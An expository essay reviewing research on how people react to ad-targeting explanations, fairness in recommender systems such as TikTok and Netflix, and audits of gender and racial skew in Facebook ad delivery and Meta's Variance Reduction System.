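### Explanations that reveal gossip or guesswork

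Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, argue that people judge advertisers by the rules they apply to friends. A woman might tell two friends herself that she is trying to lose weight, but object if one of them had told the other instead. She might also object if a friend guessed it and said so. The friend knows the same thing in every case, but the *information flow*, the route the information takes, is different.

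Researchers asked 149 people how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (completely agree), that Facebook should use each of 30 practices to personalise ads. Agreement averaged 4.58 for practices that used information from within Facebook and 3.05 for those that used information from other websites. It averaged 4.08 for facts users had stated and 3.11 for facts the company had inferred.

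Two experiments then tested what happens when an ad reveals these practices. In one, 449 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk browsed a list of films and then saw an ad for an invented online bookshop. In the other, 348 workers filled in a short profile and later saw an ad for an online art gallery. Some participants saw a one-sentence explanation beside the ad, and others saw none. Interest is the average of two ratings, for visiting the site and for buying from it. A separate group, who did not see the ads, rated how acceptable each practice was. Interest and acceptability were both rated from 1 to 7.

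| Explanation beside the ad | Acceptability | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| **Bookshop** | | |
| None | – | 3.87 |
| Clicks on this site | 4.92 | 3.56 |
| Clicks on a third-party site | 3.07 | 2.83 |
| **Art gallery** | | |
| None | – | 2.96 |
| Information you stated | 4.55 | 3.10 |
| Information we inferred | 3.54 | 2.52 |

Only the less acceptable explanations significantly reduced interest compared with no explanation, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation for tracking on another site and 0.3 for inference. People apparently did not expect these ads to suit them less, because in a separate test they thought the ads would fit their needs about equally well whichever explanation they read.

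Explanations can even increase clicks. In spring 2017 the researchers worked with the operator of websites where loyalty programme members spend their points. On one company's site, with 9,079 users, the heading over a list of products was either "Recommended" or "Recommended based on your clicks on our site". The longer heading raised the propensity to click from 0.09 to 0.10 and the time spent on the products' pages from 6.4 to 8.5 seconds. On another company's site, with 1,862 users, "based on what you've shared with us" raised the propensity to click from 0.08 to 0.12, but spending did not change significantly.

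Kim and colleagues attribute these gains to trust, since members tend to trust a company whose programme they have joined. But they acknowledge that they did not vary trust on these sites. The plain heading could also have referred to bestsellers, so the longer one may have worked by telling people that the list was personal.

They also studied 414 Facebook users who looked up the explanation for the first ad in their own feed. Users were more interested in the ad when its explanation cited more acceptable practices, but only if they trusted Facebook enough (above 3.56 on a seven-point scale). This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the ads differed in more than their explanations. For example, people may find it more acceptable to be shown an ad because they follow a shop on Facebook, but they may also be interested in the ad because they already like what the shop sells.

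### Which ads people want explained

The experiments showed people explanations they had not asked for. Lee, Logas and colleagues (2023), in *When and Why Do People Want Ad Targeting Explanations?*, instead asked people which ads they wanted explained. For four weeks, 60 Firefox users ran a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw. Up to six times a day, it showed them a recent ad and asked whether they wanted to know more about why it was targeted at them. They said yes for 1,281 of 4,251 ads, or 30%.

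That figure is a rough guide to demand. The researchers described all the ads as targeted, although some were not, which may have made people more curious. Saying yes also took no effort, whereas on a real website people must notice a small icon, click it and read what appears.

Surprise was the best predictor of wanting an explanation. Each extra point on a five-point scale of unexpectedness multiplied the odds by about 3.3, and each extra point of creepiness multiplied them by about 1.6. People therefore tended to want explanations for ads that already puzzled or bothered them. Participants in the tote bag and bookshop experiments may not have been looking for an explanation, so their reactions may not reliably show how people feel about one they have looked for.

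In interviews, 36 participants gave their reasons for wanting an explanation. Some wanted to test a theory, such as one participant who had talked about tacos and then seen an ad for them. Others wondered how a company knew their location, or felt insulted, like the participant who saw an ad for free groceries and wanted to know what had prompted it. One wanted to know which data were responsible so that he could delete them.

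People who didn't want an explanation often thought they already knew the reason or had no interest in the ad. Some felt helpless, including a participant who said of data collection that "they're gonna do it anyways". So even if few people click on an explanation, the rest aren't necessarily content.

### Vague explanations and unwelcome details

Many of the explanations people do find are unsatisfying. For *Communicating Algorithmic Process in Online Behavioral Advertising* (2018), Eslami, Krishna Kumaran and colleagues recruited 32 people from the San Francisco area. Participants read the explanations attached to their own ads, looked up the interests Facebook had inferred about them, and used Facebook's advertising tool to target an ad at people like themselves.

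Vague explanations, such as one that mentioned only "browsing activity", confused 20 participants. Most (22) preferred explanations with specific details, such as a website they had visited, their age range and their location. But four found it creepy when an explanation mentioned the exact products they had viewed. Vague explanations could be creepy too, because they left people to form their own suspicions. One participant concluded that the advertiser had been reading her email and didn't want to admit it.

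Participants also wrote their own explanations. One man aimed an ad at young music fans with a particular income who rented their homes, but his explanation mentioned only youth and music. He had chosen to use income himself, but still preferred not to read about it. Another participant said, "I don't want to know that they know that information."

*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Zilbershtein, Barile and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, found a similar reluctance. It had 864 people write, revise or rate explanations of why invented users of a video service had received particular ads. Of the 288 raters, about 79% agreed that they understood why the user had received the ad, but only 58% agreed that the user would be satisfied with the explanation. Some participants wanted to leave out age and gender even though they accepted that advertisers used them. However, participants were guessing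 what a stranger would like, and they might be more curious about their own ads.

Satisfaction is therefore a poor test of an explanation, since people may prefer one that tells them less. Eslami and colleagues also warn that a satisfying explanation can be misleading or false. The Conversation's *Facebook's transparency efforts hide key reasons for showing ads* describes an example in which researchers told Facebook to show ads only to people whose email addresses they had uploaded. Facebook added to every explanation that the advertiser might want to reach adults near the user's location, although the researchers had not chosen one. A user who accepted that explanation would have judged a reason supplied by Facebook instead of the advertiser's choice.

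*What Twitter Knows* (Wei, Stamos and colleagues, 2020) used targeting data from 231 participants' own Twitter accounts. Advertisers often uploaded lists of specific users, looked for people who resembled their existing customers, or used retargeting. Earlier researchers had paid little attention to these practices, which participants considered among the most invasive. Yet participants found the study's explanations more useful and easier to understand than Twitter's, which suggests that people can appreciate an explanation while disliking the practice it describes.

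### Needless alarm or lost ignorance

An explanation can make targeting seem fairer because the company is being open, and less fair because of what it reveals the company did. People can therefore consistently ask for an explanation and then object to what they learn. A single question about fairness would combine the two effects. The seltzer experiment by Shaddy and colleagues measured fairness, but it compared two explanations, so it can't show how people would have rated the ad without an explanation.

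It is harder to say whether people are right to become more worried. Perhaps explanations frighten people needlessly by drawing attention to harmless practices. Or perhaps people were comfortable only because they did not know what companies were doing. The two accounts predict different results:

| Test | If the alarm is needless | If comfort rested on ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfully explain an ad that used no tracking | Concern rises anyway | Concern hardly rises |
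| Ask people beforehand which data they think companies use | Those who guessed correctly react as strongly as the others | Those who guessed too little react most |
| Describe the practice in full and ask again a month later | Concern fades | Concern lasts |

Existing studies come closest to the test in the top row. In the Penn State experiment, the cue raised concern most where no retargeting had occurred, which suggests needless alarm. But a cue that offers an explanation without giving it invites people to imagine one. The bookshop experiment stated the reason. Citing clicks on the same site had little effect on interest, while citing clicks on another site had a large effect. People distinguished between the two practices, which is evidence against the idea that any mention of data scares them.

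People also seem to underestimate what companies collect. Kim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Morey, Forbath and Schoop in which fewer than 20% of people realised that they shared their communication history, IP addresses and web-surfing history when using a standard browser. Ignorance therefore seems the better explanation of people's earlier comfort with tracking across websites. They disapprove of the practice when a researcher asks about it directly, but otherwise seem not to think about it.

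Learning more about their advertising profiles can also calm people down. At the start of the study by Eslami and colleagues, 12 of the 32 participants believed that advertising algorithms understood them very well. As they explored their profiles, 26 came to think less of the algorithms. One worked out that Facebook had listed kayaking as an interest because she used Kayak, a travel app. The researchers report that fear often subsided once people saw such errors. This relief may be no better founded than the fear was, since Facebook can get a hobby wrong and still be right about someone's income.

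The test in the bottom row of the table could be misread for a similar reason. Concern might fade within a month because people had understood the practice and decided it was harmless, or because they had resigned themselves to it. Researchers would need to ask about fairness and acceptability as well as worry, since a resigned person may stop worrying but still think the practice unfair.

### Settings that few people open

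The Penn State researchers suggest pairing explanations with tools that let people choose which ads they see, but their experiment did not test such tools. Controls could improve perceived fairness by giving people a say in the procedure and a way to correct mistakes. If Nadia removes herself from "Parents of toddlers", she might feel that Google has treated her more fairly, or she might think it unfair that she had to find the page and fix an error she did not make.

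People may also feel more in control than they are, since a switch may leave some of the data in use. Kim and colleagues suggest that perceived control might offset the damage done by an unwelcome explanation, but they point out that it could mislead people if it gave them no real power.

An experiment on fairness would have to assign the controls at random. One group could get a working switch for targeting, another a switch that changes little, and a third none. Everyone would then rate their sense of control and the fairness of the targeting. Comparing people who already use ad settings with people who don't would be much less informative, because those who dislike targeting are presumably more likely to look for the settings.

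There is also no good estimate of how many people use these settings. Only five of the 32 participants in the study by Eslami and colleagues knew that ads came with explanations, and none had seen the page where Facebook listed their interests and let them adjust their ad preferences. Most of the Facebook users surveyed by Büchi and colleagues had not visited the list of interests either, and those who had may not have changed anything on it. Many people in the 2019 three-country survey had changed their Facebook privacy settings, but those settings also cover matters unrelated to ads, such as who can see a post.

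Many newer services lack these controls. Rijo (2026), in *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing*, reports that fewer than half of the AI products audited let users stop the sharing of their data for advertising. Such an audit counts the controls that exist, but users may not notice when a service adds one.

### Paying to remove the ads

An ad-free subscription is the most drastic control on offer, and many people think it should also reduce data collection. In *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?*, Mousavi, Zannettou and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the European Union in May 2025. After excluding inattentive respondents, they had a sample of 255 people, made up of 78 legal professionals, 90 technology professionals and 87 people in other jobs, whom they treated as the general public.

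| Answered "yes" | All respondents | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms *should* collect less data about ad-free subscribers | 69% | 67% |
| Platforms *would* collect less | 17% | 17% |
| Unchanged collection would affect the decision to subscribe | 34% | 29% |

The two questions about data collection separate what people think is right from what they expect, which many surveys don't do. Among respondents who said platforms should collect less data, 63% doubted that platforms would.

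Some respondents who answered "should" gave reasons based on fairness, although the questions did not use that word. The most common reason (37%) was that platforms no longer needed the data for targeted ads. Another 28% said that paying should stop platforms from making money from their data. Some of those who saw no need for a reduction argued that subscribers had paid only to remove the ads, or that platforms needed data for other features. People may therefore disagree about whether continued collection is fair partly because they have different ideas of what they have bought.

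The sceptics had some justification. Two of the researchers subscribed to ad-free versions of Instagram, Facebook and X for a month and compared copies of their data from before and during the subscription. Of the files they classified as relating only to advertising, Instagram removed four of seven, Facebook five of 12 and X none of six. X also kept recording events in two mobile apps, such as installations and logins, in a file meant for linking those events to ads. The comparison covered only two people's accounts, so it cannot show how common this is, but it does show that paying to remove ads does not always stop the collection of advertising data.

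The 34% who said that unchanged data collection would affect their decision were predicting their own behaviour without being asked to pay. Among those who said it would not, 30% said this was because data collection was inevitable and 28% because they mainly wanted to avoid ads. Some people would therefore buy a subscription while believing that the platform should collect less data, so a sale is weak evidence that the customer thinks the terms are fair.

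## Whether people find recommendations fair

Few researchers have asked people directly whether recommendations are fair, and those who have mostly asked about the respondent's own feed. In a survey in late 2022, American TikTok users leaned towards saying that traits such as race and gender did not limit what the app recommended to them, but many contradicted themselves in other answers. Users seldom think about fairness to the people whose videos, songs or goods a platform recommends until an interviewer brings it up, and then many call it important. But some TikTok users already believe the app hides videos about certain groups, and they try to counteract this with their own likes and shares.

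### Fair to viewers and fair to creators

Recommender systems affect creators and sellers as well as users, because they influence who gets an audience. A singer on Spotify or a seller on Amazon may depend on recommendations for a living. Researchers therefore distinguish fairness to users, who may get recommendations of unequal quality, from fairness to *providers* (the creators and sellers), who may get unequal exposure.

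Suppose a music app has 100 listeners and each day fills the one slot at the top of its homepage with a song by Mira or by Tom. Every listener enjoys Mira's songs slightly more, at 8 out of 10 compared with 7 for Tom's.

| How the app fills the slot | Listeners per day (Mira, Tom) | Average enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets their favourite | 100, 0 | 8 for everyone |
| The 50 newest users always get Tom | 50, 50 | 7 for new users, 8 for the rest |
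| Each listener alternates between the two | 50, 50 | 7.5 for everyone |

The first ranking is fair to listeners, but Tom gets no audience even though he is nearly as good. The second is fair to the singers but treats new users worse than old ones. Alternating between the two rankings treats both sides equally, but every listener loses half a point.

Wang (2023), in *Investigation of User Perception on Fairness Issues in Two-sided Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis at the Swiss university EPFL, gives the general formula for combining the two sides:

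λ × (inequality among providers) + (1 − λ) × (inequality among viewers)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much providers count. If each inequality is the actual gap divided by the largest possible one, the first ranking has a gap of 1 between the singers and 0 between listeners, while the second has a gap of 0 between the singers and 0.1 between listeners. With equal weights, the first scores 0.5, the second scores 0.05 and alternating scores 0, the best possible score. The formula measures only inequality, so an app that gave everybody songs they hated would also score 0 if listeners were equally dissatisfied and singers got equal exposure. Designers therefore also have to consider how good the recommendations are.

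Another standard in the thesis is *envy-freeness*, which a system meets if nobody would rather have someone else's recommendations. The first ranking meets it, but the second doesn't because new users would prefer the recommendations other users get. Envy-freeness lets groups receive very different recommendations as long as each group is content with its own, but it doesn't help Tom.

Some users can also get worse recommendations than others without anyone intending it. In *User Altruism in Recommendation Systems*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) describe a mathematical model of software that simplifies its task by keeping only the strongest patterns in users' ratings. If 90 of 100 listeners love pop and 10 love folk, the folk pattern may be too weak to keep, and the folk fans will get pop too.

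Providers can lose exposure because of viewers' prejudices. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (Orphanou, Otterbacher and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which online marketplaces for freelancers ranked women and people of colour lower, partly because other users had given them lower ratings. It also cites a study in which users of a search tool for academic papers disproportionately favoured authors who shared their national origin. Software that gives these users exactly what they want will please them but reduce the exposure of authors who don't share their origin.

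In interviews for *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022), people who build commercial recommender systems said they pay attention to fairness both between users and between items. Surveys of users have mostly covered only fairness between users.

### Judging a feed without seeing anyone else's

Fedorova and colleagues did put questions about both sides to 100 American users of Prolific on 7 May 2025. The last part of their questionnaire asked:

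- whether recommendations are equally accurate for different types of users, such as people of different genders, ethnicities or ages (from "very unequal" to "very equal");
- whether the amount that platforms promote different types of users' content is fair (from "very unfair" to "very fair");
- whether social media and streaming companies should make efforts to increase the fairness of their platforms (support, oppose or unsure).

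They do not report the answers to any of the three questions, and some of the answers would have been hard to interpret. The first question is about equality, which respondents cannot observe and might not equate with fairness. A person could believe that folk fans get worse recommendations and think this fair, because so few of them give the software data to learn from. The question about companies mentions no trade-off, and few people will oppose fairness when it requires none. Asking whether listeners would give up half a point of enjoyment so that Tom gets an audience would reveal more.

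Wang's thesis reports answers from American TikTok users surveyed on Mechanical Turk in November and December 2022. Wang offered 1,300 paid places, received 1,287 completed surveys and kept 630. Wang rejected the largest group, 373 responses, because people had spent less than three minutes on the 51 questions and introductory pages. Another 266 rejected responses came from people who did not report more than six months' experience with TikTok.

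Respondents rated statements such as "My race doesn't limit the content recommended to me" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Similar statements covered age, gender, religion, location and social connections. The four statements that Wang kept in the final analysis had average ratings between 3.66 and 3.79, above the neutral midpoint of 3.

Some of that agreement probably came from a habit of saying yes. The questionnaire contained seven pairs of roughly opposite statements, and Wang offered a bonus to people who answered at least five pairs consistently. Only 429 of the 630 respondents earned it. Average agreement that the recommended items suited respondents' needs and preferences was 4.01, so average agreement that TikTok "wrongly infers my interests" should have been about 1.99, but it was 2.89. If the habit raised both answers equally, it added about 0.45 of a point to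 each. Subtracting that from the averages for the fairness statements leaves about 3.2 to 3.3, barely above neutral. The correction is rough because the paired statements are not exact opposites, but it shows that the original averages are weak evidence of agreement.

The word "limit" is also a problem. A woman may know that TikTok shows her more make-up videos because of her gender and not feel limited by it. She also cannot compare her feed with a man's, so her agreement may mean only that she has noticed nothing wrong. Although the thesis is about two-sided systems, these statements concern only the viewer's side, so a creator whose videos TikTok shows to hardly anyone could still agree with all of them.

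Wang also used a path model, in which people who found TikTok easier to use tended to rate it as fairer (a coefficient of 0.36), and those who rated it as fairer tended to have a better attitude towards using it (0.25). Wang suggests that an easy app seems more transparent and therefore fairer. It is equally likely that people who enjoy TikTok approve of everything about it, just as the workers who passed the Mechanical Turk qualification rated the algorithm more favourably. A single survey can't separate these explanations, and a tendency to agree with any statement would also produce positive links between favourable ones.

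### Fairness to sellers as a new idea

Interviews are a better way to find out whether people have thought about providers at all. For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 students aged 18 to 32 at a large American university, half of them in computing or related fields. Participants understood the basics of recommendation fairly well. One explained that if many people who bought a hammock also bought a sleeping bag, the system might recommend a sleeping bag to the next hammock buyer.

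Very few participants had considered whether recommendations were fair to providers, but after a short discussion many said this was important to them. One said they had not thought much about it "from a seller's perspective", then added that new musicians on Spotify are probably at a disadvantage to established ones.

The interviewers then asked about Kiva, a non-profit website where people lend small sums to borrowers who lack access to ordinary finance. If Kiva used a recommender system, lenders would be the viewers and borrowers the providers. A system that kept recommending the same kinds of borrower could leave others without loans, so Kiva might want to promote borrowers from regions that receive too little funding. Participants considered how the site should explain this promotion to lenders.

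Most participants wanted an organisation to describe its fairness goals, either in a short explanation or on a separate page. Many wanted to know why borrowers in a particular region were short of funds and what good a loan there could do. Several favoured one general explanation for all recommendations, while others discussed attaching a brief one to each borrower.

Several participants also wanted to choose between fair recommendations and purely personalised ones. One called fairness-aware recommendation "manipulative in some sort of way" and wanted the site to list the borrowers without singling any out. Sonboli and colleagues agree with these participants and advise designers not to nudge users, even towards fairness.

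This advice has a drawback for providers. If most lenders switched the fair ranking off, the neglected borrowers would be no better off than before, and lenders, who have nothing to lose, would have made that decision. But lenders who discovered that Kiva had secretly reordered its list might stop trusting the site, which would hurt every borrower. A fair ranking that is on by default, openly explained and easy to switch off seems a reasonable compromise. Whether it would help borrowers depends on how many lenders leave it on, which can't be predicted from interviews.

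The students' enthusiasm may also be exaggerated. Sonboli and colleagues acknowledge that people may have told the interviewer what they thought she wanted to hear, especially about a charity, and that people might care less about the providers on a food delivery app. The students also gave up nothing by expressing concern for poor borrowers. In the food assistance survey by Koenecke and colleagues, most people accepted a lower total to help a neglected group even when shown the numbers. This makes the students' answers more believable, although the survey respondents weren't giving up anything of their own either.

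Students are also unlikely to be the people an unfair system would harm most. Woodruff (2018), in *Public Perception of Algorithmic Fairness*, describes workshops and interviews with 44 Americans who were Black, Hispanic or of low socioeconomic status. They too were largely unfamiliar with algorithmic fairness, and they tended to underestimate the scale and impact of algorithmic systems. The research paper, *A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, covers systems that affect jobs and finances as well as those that choose what people see, so it cannot show how participants would judge a video feed specifically.

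Many participants had presumably experienced discrimination, but those unfamiliar with algorithmic unfairness did not know that software could be involved. Participants said that a company's fairness or unfairness could substantially affect their trust in the company or its product. Woodruff works for Google, which has an obvious interest in that answer, but the finding does not flatter the company. It suggests that the public is calm about recommendations partly because some people have not heard of the problem.

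### Users who think TikTok hides people like them

Some TikTok users raise the question of fairness without being asked. For *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 American users, who believed that the app's main feed suppresses content related to marginalised groups, including those defined by race, body size, disability, class and sexuality. Fedorova and colleagues, who cite the study, say that users with such beliefs deliberately engage with the content they think TikTok is suppressing, so that the app will recommend it to others. Larger campaigns have urged people to like, comment on and follow the work of particular creators. In May 2020, for example, TikTok users protested in support of Black creators who said the app was censoring them.

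The belief that TikTok hides certain people is harder to dismiss than the belief that phones listen to conversations. In March 2020 The Intercept reported that TikTok had told its moderators to suppress posts by people who looked ugly or poor. These moderators were human staff, so a user could be right that TikTok hid certain people but wrong to blame the algorithm. An individual creator can almost never identify the cause of low views. A video by a disabled comedian may get few views because viewers didn't find it funny, because a moderator suppressed it, or because the software has learned from viewers who scroll past disabled people.

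The survey by Fedorova and colleagues gives a first idea of how many people try to influence what others see. Of the 100 respondents, 92 thought their actions affected their own future recommendations and 57 thought they affected other people's. Twenty had interacted with something so that the platform would recommend it to others, and 20 had avoided something so that it wouldn't. Eight had done both, so 32 had done at least one. Even if the respondents had been a random sample of 100 Americans, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 42%.

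Only some of these people were trying to make the platform fairer. Of the 20 who had promoted something, 16 mentioned sources they liked or morally supported, and six mentioned charity. One person had liked, shared and saved a video by a woman raising money for a personal cause. Of the 20 who had avoided something, eight wanted to limit content they considered harmful, seven gave political reasons, and two did not want others to know what they looked at. Fedorova and colleagues call all this *altruism*, but a fan who boosts an already famous singer makes exposure less equal.

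Boosting might work if enough people took part. Fedorova and colleagues simulated it using reviews by nearly 19,000 users of Goodreads, a website for readers. In the simulation, a third or a half of the romance fans also reviewed books in a less popular genre. Recommendations for readers with minority tastes improved by as much as 15 times on the researchers' measure of welfare, and no group did much worse.

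However, only 22 of the readers had minority tastes, and even the smaller campaign needed about 2,500 romance fans. When half the romance fans joined in, readers of the boosted genre gained little, while readers of other minority genres gained more. Users who boost a disabled comedian's videos may likewise have little idea who benefits.

### Netflix artwork and the race of the viewer

A recommendation can also seem unfair because of how a service presents it. Netflix chooses which of several pictures to show each member for a title. For the same film, a fan of comedies may see a picture of a comedian, while a fan of romances may see one of a couple. In October 2018 the writer Stacia L. Brown asked other Black members whether Netflix also showed them pictures of Black cast members. It had offered her *Like Father*, a comedy starring the white actors Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer, with a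 picture of two Black actors who had small parts. Other members reported similar examples.

Netflix replied that it does not ask members for their race, gender or ethnicity and so cannot use this information to personalise what they see. It said it relied only on viewing history.

Both sides could be right. If Brown had watched many films with Black leads, software with no data on her race could have predicted that she was more likely to click on pictures of Black actors. Her viewing history would then have acted as a proxy for race. In the experiment by Plane and colleagues, people partly excused the use of a similar proxy, visits to job sites, so Netflix's answer might satisfy some people.

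In its reply, Netflix addressed only the data it used, but viewers had also complained that the picture misrepresented the film. A viewer who chose *Like Father* to watch Black actors would have felt cheated even if Netflix had picked the picture at random. A more accurate picture would have met this objection without any change to the data. The public complaints show what some viewers objected to, but not how many others noticed the pictures or minded them.

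### News chosen by editors or by past reading

Poor recommendations may matter more for news than for films, because people who never see an important story may not learn that they missed it. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, has asked people in many countries whether various methods of selecting stories are a good way to get news. In 2016, 36% approved of selection based on what they had read or watched before, and 30% approved of selection by editors and journalists. In early 2023, the figures were 30% and 27%.

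Personalised selection was still slightly ahead of selection by editors in 2023, but it had lost more support, and most people did not endorse either method. The drop therefore looks more like general discontent with how news reaches people than a return to trusting editors. In both years, roughly half of respondents worried that more personalised news would make them miss important information. Someone can approve of personalisation and still share this worry, since a feed that suits her interests will tend to leave out what she doesn't yet know she should care about.

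These questions measure approval and concern, not whether people find recommendations fair. The survey also leaves out how recommendations affect providers. For example, a local newspaper may lose its readers if the software promotes celebrity stories because they get more clicks.

### Ads and recommendations side by side

Existing studies don't establish whether people judge ads more harshly than recommendations based on the same data. Kozyreva and colleagues asked the same respondents about both, but only about acceptability, not fairness. Rasel and colleagues ask about the fairness of both in their Bangladeshi questionnaire but have reported no answers. Alashwali interviewed Google users in Saudi Arabia. Some liked tailored content, including ads and YouTube videos, while others disliked the tailored ads, but the interviews did not include a measure of fairness.

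Comparing results from separate studies would be misleading because participants were answering different questions. TikTok users said whether their own traits limited their feed, while people asked about the demographically targeted seltzer ad rated a company's strategy. The TikTok users' average was higher relative to the length of the scale, but that doesn't show that people find recommendations fairer.

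People may judge recommendations more leniently or more harshly than ads. They may be more suspicious of an ad because somebody has paid to show it to them, and think of a recommendation as a service, although the platform profits from both. But thinking of recommendations as a service may also lead people to hold them to a higher standard and feel more let down by a biased one. The stakes could matter more than either of these effects. Missing a suitable job on a careers website is serious whether it would have appeared as an ad or a recommendation, while a poor film suggestion is trivial in both cases.

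An experiment could compare ads with recommendations while holding the data and the stakes constant. Participants would read that YouTube had used the viewing history of a user named Nadia to show her a video about a new car. Half would read that the video was an ad, and half that it was a recommendation. A second pair of stories would replace the car with a job, and some versions would add that men had seen the same video more often than women. Each participant should rate one story before seeing any other, because people who compare an ad with a recommendation may invent a difference they would not otherwise feel.

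## What studies of real ad exposure show that users cannot see

People cannot tell from their own screens whether a platform is excluding them from some ads, because they never see the ads it shows only to others. Researchers find out by buying ads and measuring who receives them, or by collecting the ads that many people see. In 2019, Facebook showed some job ads to audiences that were 90% male and others to audiences that were 85% female, although the advertiser had not targeted by gender. Meta has since changed how it delivers housing ads in the United States, but the change seems to have had little effect on job and credit ads.

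Most opinion studies describe how an advertiser chose its audience but not what the platform did next, so people may approve of a rule without knowing its results.

### What a missing ad reveals

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women in Nadia's town are eligible to see an ad for an electrician's apprenticeship. The platform shows it to 300 of the men and 100 of the women. Nadia doesn't see it, but neither do 899 other women and 700 men, so nothing on her screen looks odd.

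Even a suspicious user would learn very little from not seeing an ad. Suppose Nadia thinks it equally likely that the platform shows the ad to 20% of men and 20% of women, or to 30% of men and 10% of women. She has an 80% chance of missing the ad in the first case and a 90% chance in the second, so missing it should raise her estimate that delivery is unequal from 50% to only 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7). She would also need to know that the ad exists, which she normally wouldn't.

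Asking friends hardly helps users detect a difference in who sees an ad, because the group is too small. Among ten men and ten women, about three men and one woman would have seen the ad, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 100 of each, about 30 men and 10 women would have seen it, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, point out that exclusion was easier to notice in older media. A woman who wanted to see ads aimed at men could buy a men's magazine. On Facebook she can change the gender on her profile, but other people would see the change. She can delete some of the interests Facebook has inferred about her, but she cannot control a guess that she is not interested in something, such as working at a lumber yard.

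### Same settings, different audiences

Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on Facebook ads to test whether delivery alone could produce unequal audiences. They advertised 11 kinds of job, with five pictures for each. All the ads had the same target audience, budget and timing. Facebook reported viewers' gender but not their race, so the researchers estimated race from location, using a target audience they had built from North Carolina's voter records.

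Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white in the most extreme cases. Ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Audiences for housing ads ranged from 51% to over 72% Black.

One cause was price. Lambrecht and Tucker (*Algorithmic Bias?*, 2016) had found that an ad for science and technology careers reached fewer women than men because young women cost more to reach. Ali and colleagues tested this by running the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. An employer with a small ad budget could therefore reach fewer women than men without intending to.

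Another cause was Facebook's prediction of who would respond. The researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square but software could still read the image. When all American adults were eligible to see the ads, men made up about 58% of the audience for the masculine pictures and 44% for the feminine ones. Viewers couldn't have been reacting to the pictures, so Facebook's software must have classified the images itself.

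The results cover only these ads, and men may be more interested in lumber jobs. A later audit tried to remove differences in qualifications by comparing ads for similar jobs at different companies. According to The Intercept (2021), Facebook showed an ad for a job at Domino's to a higher proportion of men than an ad for a job at Instacart, a grocery delivery company. The audit found no evidence of systematic gender bias when the same ads ran on LinkedIn, which suggests that a platform can avoid at least some of the skew.

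### Meta's correction and its loopholes

To settle several American lawsuits, Facebook stopped advertisers from selecting audiences by age, gender or ZIP code for housing, job and credit ads. It later did the same in Canada and the European Union, but nobody knows whether the limits apply elsewhere, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, a Turkish news report from October 2026. Ali and colleagues had warned in 2019 that such limits would not fix delivery and could make it matter more, since a broader audience gives the software more people to choose from.

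The US Department of Justice then sued Meta over how it delivered housing ads. Under a 2022 settlement, Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people seeing an ad with the people eligible to see it. In an example from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), an ad is reaching too many men, so the system changes the bids to slow delivery to men, speed up delivery to women, or both. The system doesn't explicitly use anyone's gender or race to set a bid, but if it succeeds, the effect is the same as if it had used them.

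The settlement uses a measure called *variance*, roughly the share of views that would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience. Men make up half the eligible audience for the apprenticeship ad in Nadia's town but account for 300 of its 400 views. If men and women usually see equal numbers of ads, the variance is 25%, because 100 views would have to move. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement requires 91.7% to have a variance of no more than 10% by gender, and 81% to meet the same limit by race.

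Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, show that a platform could meet these terms without helping anyone. All the changes below would reduce the variance of the apprenticeship ad to zero:

| What the platform does | Views by men | Views by women | Women who see the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 100 | 100 |
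| Shows it to 100 fewer men and 100 more women | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Shows it to 200 fewer men | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shows it three times to the same women | 300 | 300 | 100 |

Only the change in the second row means that more women hear about the apprenticeship. The settlement also counts every ad equally, whatever its size. Imana and colleagues estimate from data on political ads that exempting the largest 19% of ads, as the race target allows, could leave 79% of views uncorrected.

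The researchers then ran the first independent tests of the system, using 36 pairs of identical ads. They switched the system on for one ad in each pair by labelling it as a housing ad, although none of the ads was for housing. In the 18 pairs that measured race, variance was always above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate the target from the average of the ads run with the system, so those ads were bound to look fairly close to it. But ads as different as one for golf and one for a hair product ended up within ten percentage points of the same racial mix, which is good evidence that the system has some effect.

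On average, Meta's correction reduced the number of people ads reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. For the hair product ad, which Facebook would otherwise have shown mostly to Black women, both groups saw less of it in four of six comparisons. When Imana and colleagues instead gave each group its own campaign and budget, the ads reached more people in every group than they did under Meta's system, at a lower cost.

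Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement doesn't cover. When the researchers ran the hair product ad without a housing, job or credit label, 60% to 65% of its viewers were Black. The share was 55% to 60% when they labelled it as a job or credit ad, and 43% to 44% when they labelled it as a housing ad. They tested one ad on three audiences, but the results give little reason to think that the system protects jobseekers as much as it protects tenants.

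Audits can also miss real differences. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) shows that when auditors have to guess people's race or gender, errors in those guesses can hide skew in ad delivery unless the auditors correct for them.

### European rulings and newer audits

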